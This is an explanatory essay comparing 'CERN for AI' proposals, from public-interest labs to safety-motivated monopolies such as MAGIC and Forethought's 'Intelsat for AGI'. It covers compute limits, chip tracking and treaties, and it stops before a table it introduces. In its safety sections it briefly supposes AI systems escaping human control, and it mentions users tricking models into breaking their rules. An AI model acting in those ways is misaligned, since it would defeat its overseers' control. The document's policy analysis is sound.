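# Proposals for a "CERN for AI": public-interest laboratories and safety-motivated joint projects compared

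## What CERN is and who has proposed a version for AI

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed artificial intelligence laboratory that several governments would fund and run together, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Nobody has built one yet. Two groups have called for one for different reasons. Public-interest advocates, many of them European AI researchers, want a public-interest lab, which would use public funding to give scientists, firms and public bodies AI models and computing power that no company controls. Safety advocates want a safety-motivated joint project, which several governments would run mainly to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Some of these advocates would make it the only place in the world allowed to build such AI.

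The use of "CERN for AI" for both public-interest laboratories and safety-motivated joint projects has caused a fair amount of confusion. *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), by the American policy institute RAND, sorts the proposals into five concepts and finds no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body.

### How CERN works

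After the Second World War, Europe was losing its best scientists to the United States, and no European country could compete for them alone. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, leading physicists including Niels Bohr lobbied governments for a joint laboratory. CERN's archives record that delegates of nine countries signed the convention establishing CERN in Paris on 1 July 1953, and three more countries said they would sign shortly. The twelve founders were Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. CERN's *The European Organization for Nuclear Research is born* gives the official start as 29 September 1954, after France and West Germany had ratified the convention.

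CERN's twelve founding members pooled their money to build particle accelerators, which cost more than any one of them could sensibly spend. An accelerator drives particles such as protons to very high energies and smashes them into a target or into each other, so that physicists can study what comes out. According to Chatham House, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers took about a decade to design and build the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's best-known accelerator. Most of the people who do research at CERN are employed elsewhere. Stocker (2024), in *70 years of CERN*, counts 24 member states, around 2,500 employees and more than 12,000 visiting scientists from 110 countries.

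Anyone who wants to copy CERN's treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), has to decide what to do about two clauses in Article II. One keeps the laboratory out of military work. The other requires that whatever its experimenters and theorists find "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The quoted wording is from the text as amended in 1971, but it is the same in the original treaty, as printed by the British government in FCDO (1960). Article II makes no exception for sensitive results. Article III lets a member state withhold its own information if sharing it would harm its security, so the duty to publish falls on CERN and not on its members' laboratories.

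The same article limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and work essentially related to it. CERN must also avoid, as far as its aims allow, duplicating research already under way in its members' own institutes.

Each CERN member state pays in proportion to its average national income over the latest three years for which figures exist, and the Council, CERN's governing body, resets the scale every three years. Each state has one vote, however much it pays. A state chooses which research programmes to join, pays only for those and, on most matters, votes only on those. It normally loses its vote if its arrears exceed what it owed for the current year and the one before combined. Staff may not take instructions from any government. A new country can join only if every existing member agrees.

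### Why its admirers think it succeeded

The most persistent campaigner for a European copy is CAIRNE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe. It started in June 2018 under the name CLAIRE, and still used that name in November 2023, when CLAIRE and euRobotics' *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) put its membership at over 460. The full name has stayed the same; only the abbreviation is new. Writing in Science|Business, a news service on research policy, its chair Holger Hoos and deputy chair Morten Irgens give six reasons for CERN's success:

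1. An international treaty established it, which provides political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. It is independent of industry, of individual countries and of bodies such as the European Commission, and it takes only public money.
3. Each member country appoints one scientific and one political delegate to its governing body.
4. Its funding is large and stable, because the treaty binds the members for far longer than an election cycle.
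5. It brings people, money and equipment together in one place, enough of each to solve hard problems.
6. Scientists come from all over Europe for a while and then return home, taking what they have learned with them.

This list comes from an advocate, and the convention does not support all of it. Pairing a scientist with a government representative is a custom, which Chatham House also describes, but the convention only allows each state up to two delegates and does not specify who they should be. Funding need not be entirely public, because the Director-General may accept gifts and legacies if the conditions attached to them fit CERN's purposes. The founders' successors also wrote "one or more" laboratories into the text, so members could choose to have more than one site. The six reasons may still be right as a description of how CERN runs, but a government that copied the convention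 word for word would not automatically get a scientist on the board or a ban on private donors.

CLAIRE has also changed its position on funding. An early outline of its plan assumed contributions from industry as well as the EU and national governments, but CLAIRE later insisted on public funding alone. It intended from the start, however, that people would return home. The central facility was to have no permanent scientific staff, so that it would not drain talent from the laboratories it served.

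### Five terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence at the time. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. In AI, an accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU, built for the calculations needed to train and run a model, rather than a particle accelerator. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the total number used in training measures how much computing went into a model.

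Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do most of what people can do, but the proposals below differ on how capable a system must be to qualify.

### The proposals

The phrase "CERN for AI" was in use before CLAIRE adopted it. The reading list on CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* page goes back to June 2017 and includes an OECD Forum article from January 2018 with the question "Do we need a CERN for AI?" in its title. CLAIRE turned the phrase into a plan, which *A European Vision for AI* describes as a network of research centres around a hub with "Google-scale" computing, where researchers would meet and work for limited periods. The plan did not aim to build a particular AI model.

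By 2023 the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed what people wanted such a laboratory to do. In March LAION, a non-profit group that publishes open datasets for training AI, launched a petition for an international supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 accelerators. In *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wanted the facility to produce open-source models on the scale of GPT-4. They addressed the petition to the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) page records 3,627 signatures. In November CLAIRE, which had earlier proposed a hub, joined the robotics association euRobotics in proposing a more ambitious "moonshot" to develop European alternatives to foreign generative AI through a CERN for AI.

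The safety version came between the two. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a treaty-based laboratory that would be the world's only developer of advanced AI, with a moratorium on development by everyone else. They cite CERN as a precedent because it keeps exclusive access to the Large Hadron Collider. The comparison is a stretch, because CERN controls only its own machine and cannot stop another country from building a collider. Under its convention, it is also supposed to avoid duplicating its members' work, which is close to the opposite of a monopoly.

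In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *CERN for AI*. *CERN for AI* made trustworthy AI the proposed laboratory's core scientific problem and urged the incoming European Commission to act. The centre followed it with a detailed institutional blueprint in January 2025. A month later, at an international AI summit in Paris, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, took credit for starting the push for a "CERN of AI", as Hoos and Irgens recount in Science|Business. She may not have meant the comparison literally. A Commission spokeswoman called the reference to CERN symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, and Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of using the term for programmes that bear little resemblance to CERN.

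The two most recent plans in the table deal more openly with power between states. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computing power but not enough scale to keep up with the frontier alone. Its 29 authors include Hoos of CAIRNE and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about catastrophic risk, so the two camps share some people.

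The philosopher William MacAskill starts from the United States instead. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) shared a sketch he had written for the research organisation Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks, and do them more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The sketch comes with a warning that it is closer to work in progress than to a finished proposal, and that MacAskill does not currently plan to take it further.

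| Date | Proposal | Author | Purpose | Proposed members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CLAIRE Hub | CLAIRE | Shared equipment and a meeting place for Europe's AI researchers | European countries |
| March 2023 | Open-source supercomputing facility | Schuhmann and colleagues | Open models and public safety research, free of dependence on a few companies | EU, US, UK, Canada, Australia and other willing countries |
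| October 2023 | MAGIC | Hausenloy and colleagues | Reduce existential risk through a monopoly on advanced AI | Open to all countries, possibly with the US and China as champions |
| November 2023 | AI moonshot | CLAIRE and euRobotics | Trustworthy European alternatives to foreign generative AI by the end of the decade | EU and associated countries, including the UK; perhaps Canada, Japan and the US |
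| 2024 and January 2025 | CERN for AI report, then the CFG blueprint | Centre for Future Generations | Trustworthy frontier models and a stronger European economy | EU, with like-minded partners outside it |
| February 2025 | "CERN of AI" speech | Ursula von der Leyen | European computing power for AI | Normally EU countries |
| November 2025 | Bridge powers blueprint | Abecassis and colleagues | Frontier models for countries that would otherwise depend on the US or China | Mid-sized economies, without the US and China |
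| January 2026 | Intelsat for AGI | Forethought | Safe AGI, with no single country in control of superintelligence | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders; others may join |

CERN is no longer the only model for these proposals. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) uses Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing, and calls for middle powers to cooperate on AI as boldly. Unlike CERN, both Airbus and the satellite operator Intelsat had customers.

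### Where the likeness breaks down

CERN studies nature and doesn't sell anything, whereas a laboratory that trains frontier models produces something that companies will pay for and armies will want to use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objects to CERN as a template mainly because people will probably use AGI mostly for commerce, and less for science or war.

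Article II's publication requirement is hard to apply to AI. Publishing a frontier model's weights gives others the product and its capacity for harm, whereas publishing a measurement of the Higgs boson gives nobody a product or a weapon. Schuhmann and colleagues accept that trade-off and want the models open. Hausenloy and colleagues reject it and would bind their scientists to secrecy under threat of prison.

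Some plans modelled on CERN also depart from its ban on military work. The Centre for Future Generations lists help against threats such as cyberwarfare among the benefits of a European laboratory, and Abecassis and colleagues expect their partnership to strengthen members' military capabilities. These plans borrow CERN's shared funding and scale, but they could not operate under its convention as written.

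CERN also never had to compete with private companies, but a public AI laboratory would start behind them. Chatham House judges that their research has far outpaced the public sector's, and the laboratory might depend on those same companies for access to the best models. Brookings, a Washington think tank, conceded in 2026 that a coalition of middle powers could not match the leaders' spending dollar for dollar. However, a data centre is modular, so a new laboratory could add chips in batches and begin work far sooner than physicists could with a collider.

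Chatham House also worries that safety researchers at a laboratory devoted to technical questions may never observe some of AI's risks, because those risks appear only once people use a system.

In October 2026, CERN announced a long-term partnership with Mistral, a French AI company, to build a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. CERN has used AI on its experimental data for a decade, but it turned to a company for a model of this size. The agreement gives Mistral access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, and CERN's chief information officer said the results would be shared with the whole physics community. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, the partnership falls under RAISE, an EU initiative in which companies and foundations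 pledge AI resources to researchers.

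## The problem each laboratory is meant to solve

The public-interest case for a new laboratory starts from the aim of ending dependence on a few AI companies, and the safety case starts from the aim of preventing a catastrophe. Both need several more premises to justify building a laboratory, and the doubtful ones are those that link the problem to the laboratory.

### Dependence on a few companies

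The public-interest case runs roughly as follows:

1. A handful of companies control the most capable AI models, and schools, governments and whole countries increasingly depend on them.
2. That dependence does harm, because outsiders can neither inspect the models nor hold the companies to account.
3. Regulating the companies or slowing them down would not end the dependence, so people need an alternative.
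4. A publicly funded laboratory could build one that is good enough.
5. People could use it without going back to the same companies.

Schuhmann and colleagues made most of this case in LAION's petition of March 2023 and proposed open models as the solution. A small business could adapt an open model to its own needs and keep control of the weights and its data. Researchers could study the training data, which they cannot do when a company offers only an API, through which outsiders send questions to a model and receive answers.

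LAION also expects openness to make AI safer, because more people can look for faults. In a later letter to the European Parliament, described in The Decoder's *LAION releases new open source models and calls for EU regulations*, it cited the open-source operating system Linux as proof that outsiders find security holes early. The comparison is imperfect, because Linux developers can send out a fix, while nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

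LAION launched the petition soon after an open letter called for a moratorium on AI research. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) presents it as an alternative to that letter. Schuhmann and colleagues thought that slowing down would backfire because companies and governments would continue in secret, while public researchers would lose the ability to check advanced systems for danger. The openPetition version is blunter than the one on LAION's website. It calls the idea of slowing down "misguided" rather than "understandable but untenable", and warns that development would move into "underground areas".

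Neither version offers evidence that this would happen. A pause on training the largest new models would not stop anyone from studying existing ones, and whether developers could go underground depends on how easily they could hide a large training run. Hausenloy and colleagues think such runs are easy to detect, because they need vast numbers of chips and cloud companies already track the size of the runs they host. They admit that detection will become harder as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. So LAION's warning is weak for the largest models, which worried people most, and stronger for models that need fewer chips.

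LAION's public petition, which drew 3,627 signatures, closed on 28 June 2023. openPetition lists it as failed and records that its initiator did not submit it, although the same page gives 1 June as a submission date. By CLAIRE's count, over 2,100 AI experts endorsed CLAIRE's vision within ninety days in 2018, so LAION's public campaign was not much larger than a professional one.

In CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe* (June 2023), Hoos and Irgens argued that AI carries its makers' values into schools, hospitals and public services, and that Europe was coming to depend on systems that a few foreign companies controlled. In the moonshot that followed in November, CLAIRE and euRobotics aimed for trustworthy European alternatives by the end of the decade, meaning systems that meet seven criteria the EU had already defined. They singled out healthcare, education and law enforcement as areas where European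 values differ markedly from American and Chinese ones.

As worded, this goal is more about where AI comes from than who owns it. A European company with a good enough model could meet it, and LAION's complaint about unaccountable companies would still apply. But Hoos and Irgens also say that AI is too important to leave to industry alone. In support, they say that a single company, Celera Genomics, set out in the 1990s to sequence the human genome for profit, and that governments then launched a massive public effort.

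The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, eight years before its private rival Celera existed, so it was defending a head start, whereas a public AI laboratory would have to catch up. The genome also needed sequencing only once, but an AI model goes out of date and somebody has to pay for the next one.

Joshua Tan, research director of the organisation Metagov, and Jacob Taylor, a fellow at Brookings, call their version "public AI". They warn that if a few companies in Shenzhen and Silicon Valley get their way, almost everyone else will have to choose between dependency and irrelevance. To avoid this, they propose in the abstract of *AI Multilateralism* that a small coalition of middle powers and public-interest partners jointly own and govern computing power, data, models, evaluation and applications. They sketch a 36-month path that begins with pilots in green energy trade, the valuation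 of nature and biosecurity monitoring.

Taylor and Tan expect this to work without intricate treaties, whereas Hoos and Irgens put the treaty first among the reasons for CERN's success. Taylor and Tan are also more open to business involvement and propose a public-private laboratory. It would handle pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, and give away the resulting base models for national laboratories, universities and firms to adapt. Taylor and Tan estimate that participants could then move up to 70% of their pretraining money into distribution and later stages of training, but they don't explain how they arrived at the figure. In Public AI's *Airbus for AI*, Tan and three co-authors call the laboratory a "Public AI Company" and want it to have a credible business model.

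Their evidence that countries can cooperate in this way is Apertus, an open model built in Switzerland. An international group of laboratories and cloud providers pooled computing power so that anyone could use the model. This shows that organisations in several countries can share the work of running a model, but not that they can train a frontier model together, which is much harder. One of the providers is Amazon Web Services, so their example of public AI runs partly on the machines of a large American technology company.

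### Whether a public laboratory could end it

Guy Ward-Jackson doubts that a government can build a good enough alternative. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Open source AI critical for middle powers global standing*, he calls national frontier models "a distraction for most governments" because such models would fall behind the leading ones within months. He wants middle powers to build on open-source AI instead.

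He objects to countries acting alone, so his argument does not rule out a joint laboratory. His remedy also depends on somebody continuing to release good open models, and companies can change their minds. Open Future pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI had already moved away from its commitment to open source, ostensibly over security and responsible use. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) responds to this risk by calling for public policy to ensure that at least one fully open-source model stays close to the best proprietary ones. This goal is easier to defend than trying to beat the companies, since a laboratory that is slightly behind can still give people an alternative.

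Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about middle powers, thinks the stakes justify going further. On Tom Reed's podcast, he argues that once frontier AI becomes a core economic input, countries without their own will remain customers at best. A dominant power might use that position to demand land, a military base or a natural resource. He wants middle powers to build frontier models together. According to Reed's summary, however, the venture would have no business case and would be highly vulnerable to American coercion. Its members would face the pressure they wanted to escape, at least until they finished building.

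The weakest premise in LAION's proposal is that people could use a public model without the big companies. People can often run a program once it is published, but a large AI model needs much more. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) lists computing power, further training, deployment and oversight among the requirements, and only a few organisations can currently provide them. A town council that downloads an open model but has no data centre may end up renting one from the same companies. LAION's facility would give researchers computing power, but Schuhmann and colleagues do not discuss who would run the models for everybody else.

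The problem is bigger for poorer countries. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues (2023) examined a joint body that would develop cutting-edge AI, or buy it from companies, and distribute it to people the market serves badly. They concluded that the obstacles go well beyond access, because countries would also need education, infrastructure and local businesses that could use the technology. They were unsure whether such a body would be an effective way to promote development. Taylor and Tan's emphasis on shared infrastructure addresses part of this problem, and more of it than LAION's emphasis on open weights does.

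The newest European laboratory would pursue new lines of research instead of trying to catch up. France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) on 2 December 2026, with the European Commission's support. Its founders want to fund research that needs more resources than a university team has and is too far from the market for many investors, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. They plan to go beyond chat assistants and work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and simulation.

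Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, and that work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. That would leave less than four years to reach CLAIRE's moonshot goal. A lab starting this late has good reason not to compete on chatbots, but schools and ministries would meanwhile keep buying theirs from the same American and Chinese providers. One of EFAI's founding partners is AMD, an American chip maker, so Europe would also remain dependent on foreign hardware.

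### Danger during training

The safety case starts from a different worry and needs a different chain of premises:

1. Advanced AI could escape human control, or help people do harm on a massive scale.
2. A model may become dangerous while it is still in training, so a check on the finished product comes too late.
3. Somebody therefore has to watch the training throughout, with the power to stop it.
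4. This will work only if all such training takes place in one institution.

Hausenloy and colleagues base their MAGIC proposal on the danger AI systems pose during training. Many plans for AI governance rely on auditing finished models, which Hausenloy and colleagues call insufficient because an advanced system might improve rapidly while it is being trained. They want governments to regulate AI before anyone builds a dangerous system, as governments already do with biological weapons. They add that nobody understands the internal computations of current models, and that these models often have abilities their developers did not expect.

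One of their own examples weakens their case. They quote the chief executive of Anthropic, an American AI company, as saying that some of a model's abilities become apparent only after a million people have used it. If so, the staff of a sealed laboratory with no internet connection would miss those abilities too, however closely they watched the training.

MAGIC would start with systems about as capable as existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and redesign them until it could prove them safe. Only then would it slowly make them more capable, and if the proof failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The MAGIC paper concedes that it lacks substantial evidence that these safer designs work, so the proposal depends on future research as well as oversight.

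The step from constant oversight to a single institution is the weakest in the argument, because an inspector with the authority to halt a training run could sit in every company's data centre. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves suggest leaving medium-sized runs with their developers, under closer monitoring and regular audits by national authorities. They also admit that centralising safety research could slow it down, and that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might work instead.

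Competitive pressure is a stronger reason for a monopoly than the need for oversight. Safer designs carry what the paper calls a "safety tax": they are less capable or slower to develop, so companies that adopt them fall behind those that don't. Inspectors could remove this pressure only if they also held every company to the same standard. *Taking control* (2023) proposes the same consortium and relies on this point, arguing that a worldwide cap on computing power would let researchers study how to control powerful AI without getting locked into a race. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage also wants to explore merging frontier development into a single safe, secure and transparent project.

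Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible. In his sketch for Forethought, MacAskill puts feasibility first and asks whether an international project would be better than the three most likely alternatives. The table gives his answers.

| Alternative | What an international project might do better | What it might do worse |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Limit any one country's power and so the risk of a dictatorship that relies on AI; command more legitimacy; share benefits formally; gain a larger lead, which leaves more time to pause and less pressure to build dangerous military systems | Move slowly or make dangerous mistakes through bureaucracy; keep secrets less well, because more countries take part |
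| Private companies under regulation | Secure a monopoly, which reduces racing and leaves more time to deal with risks; improve security through government involvement | Concentrate power and invite its abuse; reduce innovation |
| A global project led by the UN | Stand a better chance of happening; make fewer concessions to authoritarian states; avoid deadlock in the Security Council | Command less legitimacy; leave China out, which could lead to racing or conflict |

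MacAskill tentatively favors the international project. Its attraction over an American project is that it spreads power among several governments, but its attraction over private companies is that it gathers development into one place. He is aware of this tension, and lists the concentration of power among his main hesitations, along with poor decisions, bureaucracy and how unusual the arrangement would be.

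MacAskill values a monopoly mainly because it would give more time during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems would improve AI extremely fast. Being able to pause for even a few months could then be hugely valuable. If progress is more gradual, a few months matter much less, but the members will still have centralised power. The case for his proposal therefore depends on the speed of AI progress, and expectations about that speed would also affect the negotiations. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet than to expect an intelligence explosion, and that this view would make an international project less likely.

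His project would also bring AGI closer, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get decisively ahead of any competitor. He says he would gladly accept earlier AGI if its developers had more control over when to stop and start. MAGIC's core mandate is to build models as safely as possible, without rushing to build the most powerful ones. Someone who thinks the present pace is already too fast could support MAGIC and oppose Intelsat for AGI, although both count as safety projects.

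### A laboratory that only studies safety

Some advocates want a shared laboratory that would study the safety of frontier models without building any. It would avoid both the cost of catching up with leading developers and the political disputes over giving one project a monopoly.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy credits the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with first publicly proposing a "CERN for AI", at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017. He was thinking of medicine at the time, and argued that some problems were too complex for individual laboratories and not profitable enough to interest Google or Facebook. EFAI's founders now justify their laboratory in much the same way.

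Shortly before the British AI summit of 2023, Marcus applied this reasoning to safety in *A CERN for AI and the global governance*. Every large technology company was doing some safety work, but he thought it had not yielded much. Nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to the facts or that users could not trick it into breaking its own rules, and nobody could get it to anticipate harm reliably. He wanted research on such everyday failures as well as on the loss of control over future systems, and he complained that the summit was concentrating on loss of control.

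His premise that companies will neglect this work is only partly convincing. Customers want accurate answers, so companies have a commercial reason to improve accuracy. They have less reason to pay for research that helps their competitors equally, or that protects people who are not their customers. Ho and colleagues argue that safety is a public good, so it may be underfunded unless people pay for it together. Chatham House suggests that a shared laboratory might supply, for example, tests of how robust models are, auditing tools and datasets for detecting harmful biases.

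Ho and colleagues developed the idea into a design called the AI Safety Project. It would be similar in scale to CERN or ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, and have its own computing power and engineers. Leading experts would work there on making advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. Britain, the United States, AI companies and civil society groups would probably have to start it, because other countries are less worried about the risks. Membership would broaden later.

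The project would get its models through agreements with the leading companies, which is the weakest part of the design. Researchers who can examine a model closely may be able to copy its weights, imitate it using its answers or work out how its developers trained it. Companies may therefore refuse to give them enough access, and if they agree, dangerous technology could leak. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, separating information into compartments and giving researchers only the access their task requires. An API is often enough for designing safety tests. Researchers need the weights to study a model's inner workings, but they may not need the latest model.

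This would make the project workable, but the companies would still decide what it could examine. Chatham House doubts that their voluntary promises of access will mean much without legal requirements. If a government required access by law, its own national safety institute could use the same right, and the case for a new international laboratory would rest on pooling money and talent.

An international laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments to reduce this risk, but leave open whether the Safety Project would be the most effective way to make progress. Chatham House raises the broader concern that technical fixes to models could distract governments from regulation and accountability.

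*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the main bottleneck in AI safety is enforcement and political will, so even a successful laboratory would produce methods that nobody had to use. Marcus would presumably reply that a government cannot enforce a standard that no one yet knows how to meet. He also called for an international agency to look for both technical and governance solutions.

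### Ownership and control

Public-interest advocates also object that the safety case concentrates on how AI behaves and takes for granted who owns it. Open Future argued in 2023 that governments should not only regulate or curb commercial AI but also use public money to create alternatives overseen by elected institutions. Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, compares a European CERN for AI to a new constitution written in infrastructure. In his view, founding the laboratory means deciding who owns and governs what, and which communities get the return.

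The AI Safety Project does badly by this standard. The companies would keep their models and profits, while governments paid part of the cost of making their products safer. MAGIC does better, because it would take the most advanced development out of private hands and share the benefits among its members. Hausenloy and colleagues also recognise that developing countries struggle to restrain global technology companies. But they call for a mechanism to share the benefits and say little about how it would work.

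Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first AGI quickly led to superintelligence. The project that built the AGI might gain such an advantage that it became, in effect, a world government. If that project were a company, its AI might answer to the chief executive, or to a board and shareholders who represent a small fraction of society. Forethought therefore prefers a government project to a company's, and a project run by several governments to one run by a single government.

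Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to the whole world, partly because it doubts that the United States would give up so much power. It also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition matters much more than extending the coalition to everyone. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten more. The conclusion follows only if representation is measured in multiples. The second step adds far more people, including most of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Somebody who starts from Kettmaier's question could therefore accept Forethought's whole analysis of private power and still reject its answer.

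Safety advocates reply that public ownership does not make a system controllable. If developers cannot explain or predict what a model will do, changing its owner will not help them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls for internal auditors in addition to the usual government oversight, even for a project already under central control. A team independent of the people who manage the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. The project would also need plans in case its weights are stolen or insiders try to seize power.

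The two objections are compatible. Even when a company's model does what the company wants, the public has no say in those aims, and public ownership helps little if a model does not do what its owners want. A laboratory meant to answer both objections would have to be publicly accountable and able to stop its own work. LAION's petition and the AI Safety Project each concentrate on one of these requirements.

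*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that politicians are unlikely to choose a version that does much for safety. The realistic option, it says, is a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the companies, and such a laboratory would probably achieve little. A pause combined with a merger of the leading developers would help much more, but the post considers their chief executives unlikely to agree to this. It recommends an international treaty limiting dangerous AI, followed by an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would still support a merged laboratory if a credible pause came with it.

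## Whether anyone else may build frontier models

LAION's and CAIRNE's plans would add a laboratory to the field and leave companies free to build frontier models. MAGIC would give its joint laboratory an exclusive mandate to train models above a set compute limit. LAION wanted open models on the scale of GPT-4, but the limit suggested for MAGIC later the same year was 10^24 FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times that limit. A country could not support both LAION's plan and MAGIC, because MAGIC's members would have had to stop LAION's project.

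### How MAGIC would close the field

Hausenloy and colleagues leave the legal details to others. But their paper and *Taking control*, by one of its three authors, Andrea Miotti, describe the main steps:

1. The United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development each impose a national moratorium. These become the basis of a treaty, which creates MAGIC.
2. MAGIC sets two limits on how much computing a single training run may use. Developers below the lower limit carry on as before, and those between the limits must satisfy a regulator. Above the upper limit, only MAGIC may train anything.
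3. Each member government orders cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to refuse any run above the upper limit. Members check on one another.
4. Members track advanced AI chips, for example by keeping a "chip directory".
5. Members stop exporting those chips, their designs and the equipment for making them to countries that stay out or break the rules.
6. MAGIC lowers the limits over time, because developers keep learning to do more with less computing.

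Miotti would require more in the middle band than the monitoring and audits that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. Before building a model, developers would have to show that its risk of causing human extinction is acceptably low. He admits that AI experts do not yet know how to show this, so a strict regulator would have to ban models in the middle band too.

Cloud companies already have the data they would need to enforce the limit. But Google is both a cloud company and an AI developer, so it would be policing itself, and no cloud company can refuse service to a developer that owns its data centre. Tracking chips would help with both problems. When Hausenloy and colleagues wrote, most businesses could buy Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, and nobody tracked where it went. But few buyers could gather enough of them to train a state-of-the-art model. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an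 estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could do so. They expect that number to rise as chips become cheaper and more money flows into AI.

The export controls would have less to achieve if China joined MAGIC, because the main countries able to build frontier models would already be members. If China stayed out, MAGIC's members would be holding back their own companies while hoping that a shortage of chips held back China's.

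Miotti proposed presenting the treaty to countries at a second summit, six months after the British one of November 2023, and getting most major AI powers to sign it within a year. No such treaty followed. He also wanted governments to build a "kill switch", a way of quickly halting a training run or withdrawing a model, and to rehearse using it. For example, he suggests a drill in which a government gets OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

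MAGIC's exemption from the moratorium is hard to justify on the proposal's own premises. If nobody knows how to build a system above the limit safely, physical security and an international staff do not change that. If somebody does find out, other countries will ask why they may not do the same. Hausenloy and colleagues could reasonably answer that MAGIC promises to stop if it cannot prove its models safe. But outsiders would need some way to check that MAGIC was keeping this promise, and its secrecy rules would make that difficult.

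### A softer version

MacAskill's sketch of an "Intelsat for AGI", written for Forethought, also calls for a monopoly, though it need not be permanent. His draft treaty is interim, and members would replace it within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first.

In the sketch's summary, members agree to stop all frontier training outside the project. But the draft treaty lets a member train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and can verify that the developer is not giving the model a meaningful ability to automate AI research. A company might therefore get permission to train a very large model for biology. The 10^27 FLOP threshold is a thousand times MAGIC's and about fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4.

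The draft treaty follows from MacAskill's main worry, AI that rapidly improves AI. It would be harder to enforce than a limit on the size of training runs, because an inspector can estimate a run's size before it starts but can't predict everything the finished model will be able to do. A model trained for biology could also turn out to be good at AI research.

Under MacAskill's proposal, countries outside the project are "in good standing" if they have verifiably not tried to train above the limit without permission and have not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Countries in good standing receive benefits such as a share of the profits, while all others lose AI-related trade. MAGIC would also share benefits, but only with countries that sign the treaty, whereas MacAskill would share them with countries that never join, provided they stay in good standing.

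MacAskill lists the right to buy frontier chips (H100-level or better) as a members-only benefit. This helps with enforcement, since a country without good chips cannot train a frontier model. It would also make non-members that follow the rules depend on the project for advanced AI. LAION's supporters fear a similar dependence on a few companies.

### How quickly a limit goes out of date

Governments care about what a model can do, and they would limit computing only because it is easier to measure. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computing produces a more capable model.

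Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A regulator would have to lower the limit at the same rate to keep the same models out of reach. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the limit after t years is 10^24 divided by r^t.

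The table applies this to MAGIC's limit, first with the threefold trend and then with progress twice as fast. It also shows how long sixteen H100s would take to reach the limit, assuming each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Scher and colleagues would let people keep that many chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

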